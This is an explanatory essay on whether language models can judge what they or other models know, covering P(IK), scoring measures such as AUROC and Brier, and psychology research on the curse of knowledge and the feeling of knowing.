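# How well language models judge what other models know, and why it matters for honesty

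## What does it mean to judge what a model knows?

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. When someone asks it which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, it answers from whatever training has left in its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. A wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one, so anyone who relies on the model also needs an estimate of whether it knows the answer.

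That estimate can come from the model itself, another model, a person, or a small statistical classifier built for the purpose. The predictor is whoever or whatever makes the judgment, and the target model is the model being judged. When a model judges itself, the judgment is a self-prediction; any other judgment is an outside prediction. Much of the interest in self-prediction comes from work on honesty. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, starts from the premise that an honest system has to report its confidence accurately, and so has to recognise what it does and does not know. Experiments can test whether the model itself is the best judge of what it knows, but only after "knows" has been defined in a way that a computer can check.

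### When a model counts as knowing

The simplest check is to ask the model a question once and compare its reply with a reference answer. But the reply is often drawn at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the replies vary, and at a temperature of one, the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong answer on the next. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) add in *Inside-Out* that the reply can change with the wording of the question. A model that always picks the most likely next word can still give a wrong answer, even when it assigns a higher probability to the right answer as a whole.

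Researchers therefore ask a model the same question many times. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at a temperature of one and used the share that were correct as the true value to be predicted. When they needed a yes-or-no label, they counted the model as knowing the answer if more than half of the samples were correct.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, keep the majority rule, with eight samples, but make it stricter. In their definition, a model knows a fact only if it passes on four questions. These ask in the direction of the source text and in reverse (where did Oasis play their first gig, and who played their first gig there), with two wordings for each direction. To "encode" a fact, a model only has to produce it when the prompt contains the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. On their 2,150 facts, frontier models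 such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% but cannot recall 25–33% unless they first write out intermediate reasoning, so for many facts, whether a model counts as knowing them depends on how it is asked.

Other papers set different thresholds. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) credits a model with latent knowledge if at least one of 50 samples is correct. *When to Trust Context* (2025) uses 32 samples and a graded scale, on which "highly known" starts at 85% correct and "maybe known" at 30%. A model that answers a question correctly a third of the time almost certainly has latent knowledge under the one-in-50 rule, "maybe" knows the answer under the graded scale, and does not know it under the majority rule.

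Gekhman and colleagues use the definition furthest from ordinary sampling. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, and they allow the ranking to come from a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. For 9% of questions, this classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This may well count as knowledge, but it is of little help to a user, who gets only what the model generates. The share of correct samples seems a better definition for deciding whether a model should answer.

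Sampling has its own weakness, because a model can answer correctly by luck. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with an example. If a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and names a number in that range at random, it will be right about three times in four.

### Before the answer and after it

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced two measures that later studies still use. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is right. To measure it, they had a model answer a question, put the proposed answer into a new prompt, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability that the model gave to "true". P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly, estimated from the question before the model answers.

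To get P(IK), they added an extra output to the model and trained it on the model's own results. If the model answered a question correctly in 20 of 30 samples, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". P(IK) depends on what is in the prompt as well as what the model has memorised. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, their largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

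P(True) is probably the more natural thing to ask for when the goal is to catch errors, but it is seriously flawed as a test of whether a predictor can judge what a target knows, because the predictor can do well just by knowing the answers itself. Suppose the target answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra. A predictor that knows the capital can mark this answer correct without knowing anything about what the target tends to know. A better-informed predictor would grade more accurately even if it understood the target no better.

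*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares predicting whether a target model is correct from the question and the target's response, P(c | q, r), with predicting it from the question alone, P(c | q). When the predictors saw the responses, Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers to a broad multiple-choice exam better than Llama3-70B did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's higher score on the exam (83.5% against 78.3%). Without the responses, the two models predicted about equally well. Showing the predictor only the letter that the target had chosen raised accuracy by 4 points for predictors trained on a single target and by 7 points for a predictor trained on eight.

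Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) reach the same position in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, which studies hallucination (fluent but false output). They argue that once the predictor sees the answer, the task becomes more like reading comprehension, so they study only judgments made from the question.

That is the cleaner test, but a predictor can still work out the answer privately and treat its own success as a sign that the target will succeed. It can also use the fact that some questions are harder than others.

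### Ability, difficulty and what is left over

Psychometrics, the statistics of testing people, has a standard tool for pulling these things apart. The Rasch model gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty, and makes the chance of a correct answer depend on the difference between them. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, fit it with 1,348 language models as the test-takers, and extend it with a term for how well a particular model and a particular question go together. In words:

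logit p = ability − difficulty + pair term

Here p is the probability that this target answers this question correctly. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), and has no upper or lower limit. A probability of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2, and 30% becomes about −0.85. Each target has a single ability across all questions, and each question has a single difficulty across all targets. The pair term is positive when the target does better on the question than its ability and the question's difficulty would suggest, and negative when it does worse.

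Without the pair term, a target with more ability would have a better chance on every question. For example, if one target had a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 30% chance on a hard one, a target with one more unit of ability would have chances of about 96% and 54%. Real models can have similar scores but get different questions right. Luo and colleagues describe two that answered 3,253 and 3,239 of 5,761 questions correctly, and on 2,158 of the questions exactly one of the two was right. In a separate test with 100 models, adding the pair term improved predictions of responses that the researchers had held back, so at least part of this kind of disagreement is systematic.

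A model's pattern of right and wrong answers can be systematic without reflecting what it knows. On 250 yes-or-no puzzles in the same data, one model correctly answered all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Another model did the reverse. A program that always gives the same reply would produce the same pattern. A predictor that had learned this habit and could solve the puzzles would forecast such a model's results perfectly without learning anything about what the model knows.

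A predictor can be good at estimating a system's ability and poor at estimating a question's difficulty. Ability is easier to estimate, since a system's name or a few graded answers provide a lot of information about it. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) found in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* that on four of five large benchmarks, a language model's estimates explained 69–91% of the differences between systems, while its ratings explained only 7–42% of the differences between questions. Difficulty takes more data to estimate. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out that a single model's errors reflect both the difficulty of a question and that model's own weaknesses, so an estimate has to draw on many answerers.

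An estimate of a question's difficulty is also the easiest thing to mistake for self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues concede in a footnote that their P(IK) classifier could be learning "how hard is this question in general?", and they compared two differently trained models to test this. Seo and colleagues list other shortcuts. For example, a predictor can score points by recognising that a question has two options, since even a guesser has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. They also criticise a test of self-knowledge that asks models to spot unanswerable questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?", because the correct label is the same for a model of any size and for a human.

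If a target is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor can forecast failure on every history question. Seo and colleagues count this shortcut as information about the question, because a predictor only has to recognise the topic to use it. But in the equation it belongs to the pair term, since another target might have the opposite strengths. Either way, an outsider could learn the pattern from a track record, a list of the target's past answers marked right or wrong. If models have privileged access, meaning information about their own state that no outside observer can use, it should appear in the part of the pair term that topic and track record don't explain.

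### Scoring a predictor

To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a target model answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, it answers 60% correctly overall.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If 60% of a model's answers are right, a predictor that gives every answer a 60% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

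AUROC measures that second ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant predictor produces only ties, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A different predictor might give 90% for easy questions and 30% for hard ones. Out of 100 questions, the target gets 60 right (45 easy, 15 hard) and 40 wrong (5 easy, 35 hard). A random correct answer is to an easy question with probability 0.75, and a random wrong answer is to a hard one with probability 0.875, so the correct answer has the higher rating in about 66% of pairs. Another 31% of pairs are ties, and adding half of them gives an AUROC of 0.81.

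The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The constant predictor scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The predictor that gives 90% and 30% scores 0.09 on the easy questions and 0.21 on the hard ones, or 0.15 on average.

| Probability given (easy / hard) | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
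|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | no | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 60% / 60% | yes | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 60% / 50% | no | 0.81 | 0.215 |
| 90% / 30% | yes | 0.81 | 0.15 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so ratings of 60% and 50% score the same as 90% and 30%. The Brier score penalizes overly cautious ratings. Its usual baseline is 0.25, the score for rating everything 50%.

The measures also give conflicting results on real data. Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest P(IK) classifier on trivia questions, and on new trivia it had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. On arithmetic, which it had not trained on, the AUROC was higher, at 0.928, but the Brier score was worse, at 0.194. On a test of completing passages of text, the Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%, because the classifier gave low probabilities throughout.

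The trivia figures are close to those of the best predictor in the table, which knows only the target's success rates on easy and hard questions. A respectable AUROC therefore doesn't show by itself that a predictor has captured the pair term. How much the best predictor could improve depends on what the target's 90% success rate on easy questions means. If the target answers each easy question correctly in nine samples out of ten, no predictor can expect a score better than 0.09 on those questions. If it always answers the same 90% of them correctly and always misses the rest, a predictor that could tell which are which would bring the score down to zero.

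These judgments matter in practice for abstention, when a model declines a question, usually by saying "I don't know". *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinical system that lacks key information about a patient and should hand the case to a clinician. If the target in the earlier example declined every question with a rating below 50%, it would be right on 90% of the questions it answered instead of 60%, but it would lose 15 correct answers in every hundred questions. To train a model to abstain, developers have to judge whether it knows the answer to each question. Judgments that track only general difficulty would teach it to decline hard questions it could have answered and to guess at easy ones it can't answer.

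## How do people estimate what others know, and where do they go wrong?

Psychologists have studied these judgments in people since the 1980s. Participants usually read a trivia question and estimate what percentage of other people, often fellow students, could answer it. This percentage is an estimate of the question's difficulty. In some experiments, participants instead estimate what one particular person knows.

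In a well-known 1999 account, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson proposed that people start from a model of their own knowledge and use it as a first guess at what somebody else knows. They then adjust the guess for anything they have noticed about the other person, such as their age or job. This usually works because people have a lot of knowledge in common, but they tend to adjust too little, and so they assume too often that others know what they know. Using one's own knowledge as the first guess is called projection, and the overestimate it can lead to is called the curse of knowledge.

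### How strong the bias is

In 1987, Nickerson, Baddeley and Freeman asked people what share of students would know the answers to general-knowledge questions. People who knew an answer gave higher estimates than people who didn't. Fussell and Krauss found the same tendency in 1992 with public figures and everyday objects.

Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, review further evidence that teachers overestimate what students know, across many ages and subjects. Explicit warnings don't reduce the bias, and rewards and penalties didn't reduce it in a 1995 study of accounting decisions. In related experiments, the effects ranged from 0.38 to more than 1 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

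The bias is much weaker in a task about beliefs. Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, gave adults a version of a test young children find difficult. In the story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated the probability that Vicki would look first in each container. Vicki has no reason to think the violin is no longer in the blue container, so participants' knowledge of its new location should not affect their estimates.

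Knowing where the violin was did seem to affect participants' estimates. Those who read that it was in the red container gave red a 34% chance, against 23% for those who read only that Denise had moved it to "another container". A third group read that it was in a purple container, which was in a less plausible place to look, and gave red 19%. Birch and Bloom concluded that people's own knowledge distorts their reasoning about someone else's beliefs, at least when the location they know about is a plausible place to look.

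Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the experiment seven more times, with larger groups than the original 50 or so. Knowing that the violin was in the red container had an effect of d = 0.20 across the seven, compared with 0.47 in the original. If the true effect is that small, the original study had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. In one experiment, participants who knew that the violin was in the purple container also gave red a higher chance than the uninformed group did (31% against 22%), which knowledge of the violin's location can't explain. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, lists one attempt, a student project, and records it as failed. There is probably a small effect, but the trivia experiments are much better evidence that the curse of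 knowledge matters.

### When projection is a sound inference

Even in the trivia experiments, a gap between the estimates of people who know an answer and those of people who don't isn't necessarily a mistake. Each person is a sample of one from the population they are judging, so whether they know the answer is weak evidence about whether others do. Suppose someone has no idea how widely known a fact is, so that every share from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. If they know the fact, their best estimate of the share of others who know it rises from 50% to 67%. If they don't, it falls to 33%. Robyn Dawes and Stephen Hoch both defended projection along these lines in the late 1980s.

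The same calculation works for a real set of questions. Tullis and Feder used 40 trivia questions, which they had given to 100 students to find out how hard each one was. On average 44% of the students knew the answer, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across questions. Let m be the average share and s the standard deviation. If a randomly chosen student knows the answer to a question, the expected share of students who know it is

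m + s²/m = 0.44 + 0.0625/0.44 ≈ 0.58

If the student doesn't know the answer, the expected share is

m − s²/(1 − m) = 0.44 − 0.0625/0.56 ≈ 0.33

The 58% is above average because a student is more likely to know the well-known facts than the obscure ones. Students with no other information should therefore give estimates 25 points higher for the questions they can answer than for the ones they can't, so a gap of this size would not be evidence of bias. The gap depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If they were all equally hard, s would be zero, and knowing which questions you can answer would not help you predict which ones others can.

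A language model can make the same inference about another model, provided that the two find the same questions hard. The inference fails when the predictor isn't typical of the group. A student who read the answers an hour ago knows them whether or not they are common knowledge, and a chemistry teacher can't learn much about what beginners know from being able to solve a problem herself. The inference can also mislead people who are wrong without realising it. Someone who immediately answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia will probably think the question is easy, and may expect most others to get it right.

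Projection becomes a bias when people give their own knowledge more weight than a sample of one justifies, or keep relying on it after it is no longer typical. An experiment has to compare people's estimates with how many people actually know the answers to show this bias.

### Over-reliance or missing cues?

People often get worse at estimating what others know once they have learned the answers themselves. There are two main explanations. One is that they rely too much on their own knowledge because they can't set it aside, so they adjust too little. The other is that they lose a cue to difficulty. Before learning the answers, they could get some idea of how hard the questions were by trying to answer them. Afterwards they may have no substitute for that cue, even if they are willing to ignore what they know.

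In Kelley and Jacoby's 1996 experiments, described in Koriat and Ackerman's *Metacognition and mindreading* (2010), participants predicted quite accurately how difficult anagrams would be for other people, presumably by trying to solve them. Their predictions became much worse when the solutions appeared next to the anagrams. Participants who saw the solution straight away lacked a cue, because they couldn't find out how long they would have needed to solve the anagram themselves.

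Tullis proposed in 2018 that people estimate what others know from whatever cues are available and noticeable. These cues include whether they can answer the question themselves, how long they took, and how familiar the answer looks once they see it. Tullis differs from Nickerson in treating one's own knowledge as an important cue but not an automatic starting point. Tullis found that people's estimates follow their own knowledge more closely when they have to answer the question first.

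Tullis and Feder then ran four experiments to separate the two explanations. In the first, 131 students answered the 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answer after each one, and estimated what percentage of students would know it without having studied it. They went through the list three times.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers correct | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Time to answer | 10.6 s | 4.9 s | 4.2 s |
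| Average estimate for others | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Average overestimate (points) | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Resolution | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Resolution is the correlation between a student's estimates and the actual percentages. Like AUROC, it measures how well the student tells easy questions from hard ones, and it isn't affected by whether the estimates are too high overall. As students learned the answers, their overestimates grew slightly and their resolution fell slightly.

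If the students had treated each of their correct answers as evidence, using the 58% and 33% worked out above, their average estimate would have risen by about 11 points between the first round and the third. It rose by only 4, so they didn't simply project what they had learned.

Tullis and Feder reached a similar conclusion by measuring how closely each student's estimates followed two cues: whether the student had answered correctly, and how long the answer took. They also measured how closely the real difficulty of the questions followed the same cues. If students relied too much on their own experience, their estimates would follow the cues more closely than real difficulty did. This happened in round 1, when the fitted weights were about 0.57 for the estimates and 0.48 for real difficulty. By round 3 the weights were about 0.30 and 0.29. Students seem to have recognised that their experience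 was no longer very informative about other people, and they used it less. Their resolution still fell, as the missing-cues explanation predicts.

In the second experiment, students saw the correct answers to only half of the questions. On the other half, their average estimates stayed within about a point of the truth in all three rounds. On the questions with answers, the fitted overestimate was about 6 points in the first round and 10 in the third, so most of it appeared after students had seen each answer once.

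However, seeing the answer also improved resolution by about 0.1, the opposite of its effect with the anagrams. Tullis and Feder's explanation is that a familiar answer to a trivia question suggests that the question is easy. The solution to an anagram probably reveals much less about its difficulty. Learning the answers can therefore make people better at ranking questions by difficulty but too optimistic about all of them.

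Resolution declined over the three rounds even on the questions whose answers students never saw, which suggests that repetition alone may explain part of the drop in the first experiment. However, the evidence for a decline in this experiment was weak for both sets of questions.

In the third experiment, students estimated what others knew without first having to answer the question themselves. They saw either a question with its answer or the question alone. They learned the answers they saw, getting 76% of those questions right on a final test, against 33% of the others. Yet neither the overestimate nor the resolution changed significantly from round to round. Students still overestimated more when the answer was on the screen, so not having to answer limited the effect of further learning but did not remove the bias.

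The most direct test was the fourth experiment, with 352 students. They first studied some of the facts once, some twice, some three times and some not at all, which made their own knowledge a poor guide to what other students would know. Half then answered each question before estimating, and the other half gave all their estimates first. As expected, the students who answered first relied more on their own experience (a weight of 0.55, against 0.48). But the two groups had almost identical resolution, at 0.48 and 0.47, whereas the students who estimated first should have had better resolution if over-reliance were the main problem.

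Tullis and Feder conclude that the main problem is a lack of useful cues. This seems right for telling easy questions from hard ones. Relying less on one cue improves the ranking only if a better cue replaces it, and these students had no better cue.

But the fourth experiment also contains evidence of over-reliance. The students' own experience predicted real difficulty with a weight of only about 0.35, so both groups relied on it far more than they should have. Students also overestimated others' knowledge much more on facts they had studied three times than on facts they hadn't studied (d of about 1 in both groups). This may differ from the first experiment because students who have studied only some of the facts can't easily tell which answers they knew beforehand. Outside the laboratory, people rarely remember where they learned something, so this may be the more realistic case. Tullis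 and Feder say their data can't settle why people overestimate. Over-reliance remains a plausible explanation for that part of the curse of knowledge, and missing cues could well contribute too.

### What people learn from judging themselves

People may use some cues about themselves without noticing, and then fail to apply them to anyone else. Koriat and Ackerman studied one such cue, the time spent memorising something. Participants studied pairs of words for as long as they liked, and estimated the chance that they would later recall the second word when shown the first. Their estimates averaged 75% for the pairs they had studied quickly and 54% for the pairs they had spent longer on. They later recalled 83% of the quick pairs and 72% of the slow ones, so they were right to expect a difference. Learners who choose their own pace spend longer on the pairs they find hard, although many people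 believe that more study leads to better memory.

Other participants began by watching a video of a student studying word pairs that they couldn't see. Koriat and Ackerman had cut the video so that she spent either 5 or 10 seconds on each pair. These participants barely distinguished between the two, giving her a 58% chance of recalling the 5-second pairs and 54% for the 10-second pairs. Participants who watched the video after judging their own recall gave 70% and 53%.

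This change apparently occurred because predicting their own recall drew participants' attention to study time. Doing the task alone wasn't enough. In a later experiment, participants studied the words but didn't predict their own recall, and their estimates for the student were 61% and 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The interviews afterwards support this. Of the participants who watched the video first, 15 said they had used study time. Nine of them thought longer study meant worse recall, and six thought the opposite. Of those who had already judged themselves, 15 used study time, and 14 of them thought longer study meant worse recall. Yet when asked how they had judged their own recall, 19 of the 20 participants in each group said they had relied on how closely the two words were related. Koriat and Ackerman interpret this to mean that people respond to their own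 effort without being aware of it, and turn it into an explicit rule only after they have watched themselves do so.

These groups were small, and the transfer was weaker in another experiment, which used unrelated words (61% against 57%). In that experiment, study time didn't predict participants' own recall, so the rule they took from judging themselves was no longer a good one. Still, the results challenge a simple version of Nickerson's account. People who watched the video first didn't use their own way of judging memory as a model for the student's, and they lacked a cue that would have shaped a judgment about themselves. Nelson and colleagues tested in 1986 whether such cues make people better judges of their own memory than an outsider would be.

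### Learning about one particular person

In most of these experiments, participants judge what people in general, or a stranger, would know. In *Differentiating Mental Models of Self and Others*, Kumar, Smyth and Steyvers (2023) studied what happens when people learn how well a specific person is doing. Their model uses the same basic equation as the Rasch model, but replaces actual ability and difficulty with the predictor's beliefs about them, which can be wrong.

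Kumar and colleagues call their model hierarchical because it has three levels. At the bottom are the signals a person can observe, such as scores, response times and feelings of confidence. In the middle are the abilities of oneself and the other person, together with the difficulty of the task. At the top is the population that both people belong to. With no information about the other person, the best estimate of their ability is one's own. People also assume that a task is as hard for the other person as it is for them. In symbols:

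other's ability = own ability + δ

The difference δ starts at around zero, and Bayesian updating moves it up or down with every score the predictor sees.

For example, suppose Georgina thinks she got half of a set of bird pictures right, and then learns that Akira got three quarters right. On the logit scale, this puts Akira about 1.1 units ahead. If Georgina expects to get only 25% of the next set right, which is 1.1 units below even odds, a full correction would lead her to expect 50% from Akira. Under the model, her prediction after a single score would fall between 25% and 50%, because she would still give some weight to her starting assumption that they are equally able.

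Kumar and colleagues compared this model with two simpler ones. In the first, people learn about the other person only from that person's scores, not from their own experience with the task, so what they expect of themselves and what they expect of the other person should be unrelated. In the second, people use their estimate of themselves for the other person too, so their predictions for the two never differ.

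In a test of the models, 128 people classified pictures of animals in 16 sets of 12, choosing among four species or breeds each time. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of another person, who was one of the 16 best or 16 worst performers in an earlier group of 68 who did the same task. Half of the participants then saw both actual scores, and the other half saw neither.

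Before feedback, participants expected strong and weak performers to score about the same. With feedback, their predictions for the two groups separated within a few sets, but they still expected the other person to score lower on sets they themselves had found hard. Only the model with shared difficulty and adjustable ability accounts for both patterns.

Without feedback, participants in this experiment underestimated their own scores by about 1.5 pictures out of 12 and the other person's by 0.6, which doesn't look like the curse of knowledge. This makes sense if people project what they believe they know rather than what they actually know. The trivia students had just seen the right answers and could be sure of them, but someone guessing between a dunlin and a limpkin is much less confident and so would assume the other person knows less.

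Feedback almost eliminated the underestimate of the other person, reducing it to 0.08 pictures. Across all participants, it also raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.27 to 0.40. But the correlation across the 16 sets, calculated for each participant and then averaged, fell from 0.41 to 0.28. Feedback helped people judge how able the other person was, but seems to have made them worse at predicting which sets that person would do well on.

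Kumar and colleagues point out that each participant followed either a strong or a weak performer, which left a narrower range of scores to tell apart. This doesn't seem to fully explain the result, because the same performers appeared equally often in the condition without feedback. Participants may have overreacted to the latest score and paid less attention to how hard the next set was.

The model cannot represent uneven knowledge. It gives each person a single ability and treats each set as equally hard for everyone, so nothing in it corresponds to the pair term. If Akira were excellent with birds and hopeless with dogs, Georgina could learn only that Akira was about average. Kumar and colleagues mention that the model could include several kinds of ability, and that another level above the population could extend the framework to judgments about artificial agents. That level would matter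 to a person judging a language model, because the questions people find hard aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

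## Can others predict a person's memory better than the person can?

People who can't recall an answer often have a sense of whether they would recognise it, which psychologists call the feeling of knowing. It seems a good candidate for privileged access, because only the person trying to remember has the feeling. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) tested whether the feeling predicts someone's later memory better than information from other people does.

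The data came from 168 students at the University of Washington. Each student answered general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of Chile, until they had missed between 12 and 21 of them. The student then saw the missed questions on a computer, two or three at a time, and chose the one whose answer they thought they were most likely to recognise. These choices gave a ranking of the missed questions, from the strongest feeling of knowing to the weakest.

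The students then took a second test on the same questions. Forty-three picked each answer from four options, and 49 picked from eight. Another 44 saw each answer for one second and later tried to recall it. The remaining 32 watched the answer flash on a screen, for slightly longer each time, until they could identify it.

Nelson and colleagues compared three ways of predicting which questions a student would do well on:

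- **Own feeling:** the student's own ranking.
- **Others' feelings:** the average rating from earlier participants who had also failed to recall the answer, and who had rated how likely they were to recognise it.
- **Others' results:** the share of earlier participants who had recalled the answer, which is a measure of question difficulty.

### Scoring the three predictors

To score a ranking, Nelson and colleagues used gamma, a correlation that compares questions in pairs. A pair counts only if the predictor ranks one question above the other and the student did better on one than on the other. Let C be the number of pairs in which the student did better on the higher-ranked question, and D the number in which they did worse. Then

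G = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma is 1 if every pair is in the right order, 0 if half of them are, and −1 if none are. Suppose a student ranks five questions from A (strongest feeling) to E (weakest), and then recognises the answers to A, C and D but not to B and E. Six pairs combine a recognised answer with an unrecognised one. Four are in the right order and two are in the wrong order, because the student ranked B above C and D. Gamma is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

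The share of pairs in the right order, V, is easier to interpret:

V = C / (C + D) = 0.5G + 0.5

In the example, V is 67%. When the second test has only right and wrong answers, V is the same as AUROC, except that AUROC counts tied ratings as half and gamma leaves them out.

Gamma compares each student's questions only with one another, so the student's overall ability doesn't affect it. In the Rasch equation, only difficulty and the pair term can affect the order. Nelson and colleagues point out that people who know their memory is poor might state more accurate probabilities than the averages would suggest. This experiment doesn't measure that kind of knowledge about one's own ability.

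### Opinions and results

| Predictor | Mean gamma | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Others' results | 0.38 | 69% |
| Own feeling | 0.28 | 64% |
| Others' feelings | 0.12 | 56% |

Both differences between neighbouring rows are statistically significant, though neither is large. Using other people's results instead of a student's own feeling to make the predictions would put about five more pairs in every hundred in the right order.

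The earlier participants' pooled results predicted what the student would recognise better than the student's own feeling did, but their pooled opinions about what they themselves would recognise were less accurate than that feeling.

The ranking of the predictors was less clear on some tests. Students' own feelings predicted significantly better than others' feelings on both recognition tests and on relearning, but not on the flashed answers. Others' results predicted significantly better than students' own feelings only on the two recognition tests, and the two were practically level on relearning. Nelson and colleagues added the eight-option group to repeat the four-option test with less lucky guessing, so the recognition result has been replicated. There is much less reason to expect the same result on other kinds of test.

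The correlations between the predictors suggest why opinions and results differ so much. A student's feelings had a gamma of 0.41 with other people's feelings, but only 0.28 with the student's own later performance and 0.19 with other people's results. Students' feelings therefore matched each other better than they matched actual performance, probably because students shared some mistakes. For example, a question about a famous person might feel familiar to almost everyone even if few people know the answer.

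Averaging many people's feelings cancels out individual quirks, and the averaged feelings followed question difficulty better than a single student's (0.30 against 0.19). But averaging can't remove a mistake that most people make. It also discards what each student knows about their own history, and Nelson and colleagues give this as the reason other people's feelings predicted poorly. Pooled results also lack this personal information, but mistaken beliefs about memory don't affect them.

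The contrast was even sharper in Isola and colleagues' experiments with photographs, which Navarro-Báez, Undorf and Bröder (2024) describe in *Predicting the memorability of scene pictures*. Participants looked at long sequences of scenes and reported any they had already seen. When Isola and colleagues split the participants into two random halves, the pictures' recognition rates in the two halves had a correlation of 0.75, so one half's results predicted very well what the other half would remember.

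People's opinions about the same pictures were poor predictors of which ones would be recognised. When 30 people said whether each picture was memorable, their answers had a correlation of −0.19 with actual recognition. Another 30 said whether they would recognise each picture later that day, and the correlation was −0.02. People tended to pick beautiful and interesting pictures, which were somewhat harder to remember.

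However, Navarro-Báez and colleagues found in their own experiments that opinions did predict which scenes people would remember. Their participants used an 11-point scale instead of answering yes or no, and their judgments improved after they had studied a different set of pictures. How informative opinions are evidently depends on how researchers collect them and what experience people have had.

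### Why the students' own feelings lost

Nelson and colleagues tested whether unreliable rankings could explain this by having students in two of the groups repeat 12 of their comparisons. The students made the same choice 83% of the time, and the changes mostly involved questions tied or next to each other in the ranking. When at least one other question separated the two, the median student made the same choice every time.

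Other people's results still did better on questions further apart in the student's ranking, where they should have had no advantage if inconsistency were the whole explanation. The gap did narrow as the distance grew. The retest came straight after the original comparisons, so some students may have remembered their choices. Even so, it seems likely that the feelings were systematically wrong. Nelson and colleagues call this a puzzle that their study doesn't solve.

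Students' feelings were most accurate for questions at opposite ends of their ranking. For the questions a student ranked highest and lowest, the student's own feeling had a gamma of 0.77, compared with 0.69 for other people's results. With 48 students, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the results suggest that a student's feeling is at least about as accurate as other people's results when the student ranks two questions furthest apart.

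The students also had some information that the difficulty figures lacked. Nelson and colleagues picked out pairs of questions that were about equally difficult, so other people's results barely predicted which one a student would get right (a gamma of 0.08). The students' feelings predicted this better, with a gamma of 0.34. Other people's results also helped where the students' feelings did not. When students had tied two questions, those results predicted which one they would get right with a gamma of 0.28.

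The 0.34 is the study's best evidence that people know something about their own memory beyond how hard a question is. In the equation, this knowledge belongs to the pair term. It may not be privileged access in the strict sense, because Nelson and colleagues use the phrase for information that other people don't happen to have, even if they could have had it. Their example is whether someone took a geography course at school, which a student can use to predict which capitals they will recognise. A friend who knew about the course could use it in the same way.

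### Combining the predictors

Since each predictor has information that the other lacks, the two together should do better than either alone. Nelson and colleagues suggested giving people the difficulty figures, or persuading them to put less weight on personal impressions. Without the figures, people may not have much to work with. They cite data from Nickerson, Baddeley and Freeman in which students estimated how many people could answer questions that they themselves had missed. The fitted line was

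estimated share = 0.29 + 0.24 × actual share

On this line, the students' estimate is 31% for a question that 10% of people can answer and 48% for one that 80% can answer. The students had a rough idea of which questions were harder, but greatly underestimated the differences in difficulty.

A later experiment, *Utilization of base-rate information during feeling-of-knowing judgments* (1992), tested the first suggestion. While judging their own feeling of knowing, half of the participants saw what share of people could recall each answer. They lowered their ratings for hard questions and raised them for easier ones, and they predicted their own recognition better than participants who hadn't seen the figures. But their predictions weren't significantly better than predictions based on the figures alone.

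Personal feelings may still add something. If gammas behaved like ordinary correlations, the best weighted combination of others' results and a person's own feeling in the 1986 data would have a gamma of about 0.43, which would put 72% of pairs in the right order instead of 69%. By this rough estimate, the gain is small enough for an experiment to miss. A formula might also combine the two sources more consistently than people do in their heads.

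### When people are the better judges

In the 1986 study, nobody tried to predict another person's memory, as the earlier participants had rated only their own chances. Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) tested such predictions in *The Feeling of Another Person’s Knowing*. They had 106 people attempt general-knowledge questions, predict which of the missed answers they would recognise, and take a multiple-choice test. For each person, an observer who had watched the attempts and a judge who knew almost nothing about the person also made predictions.

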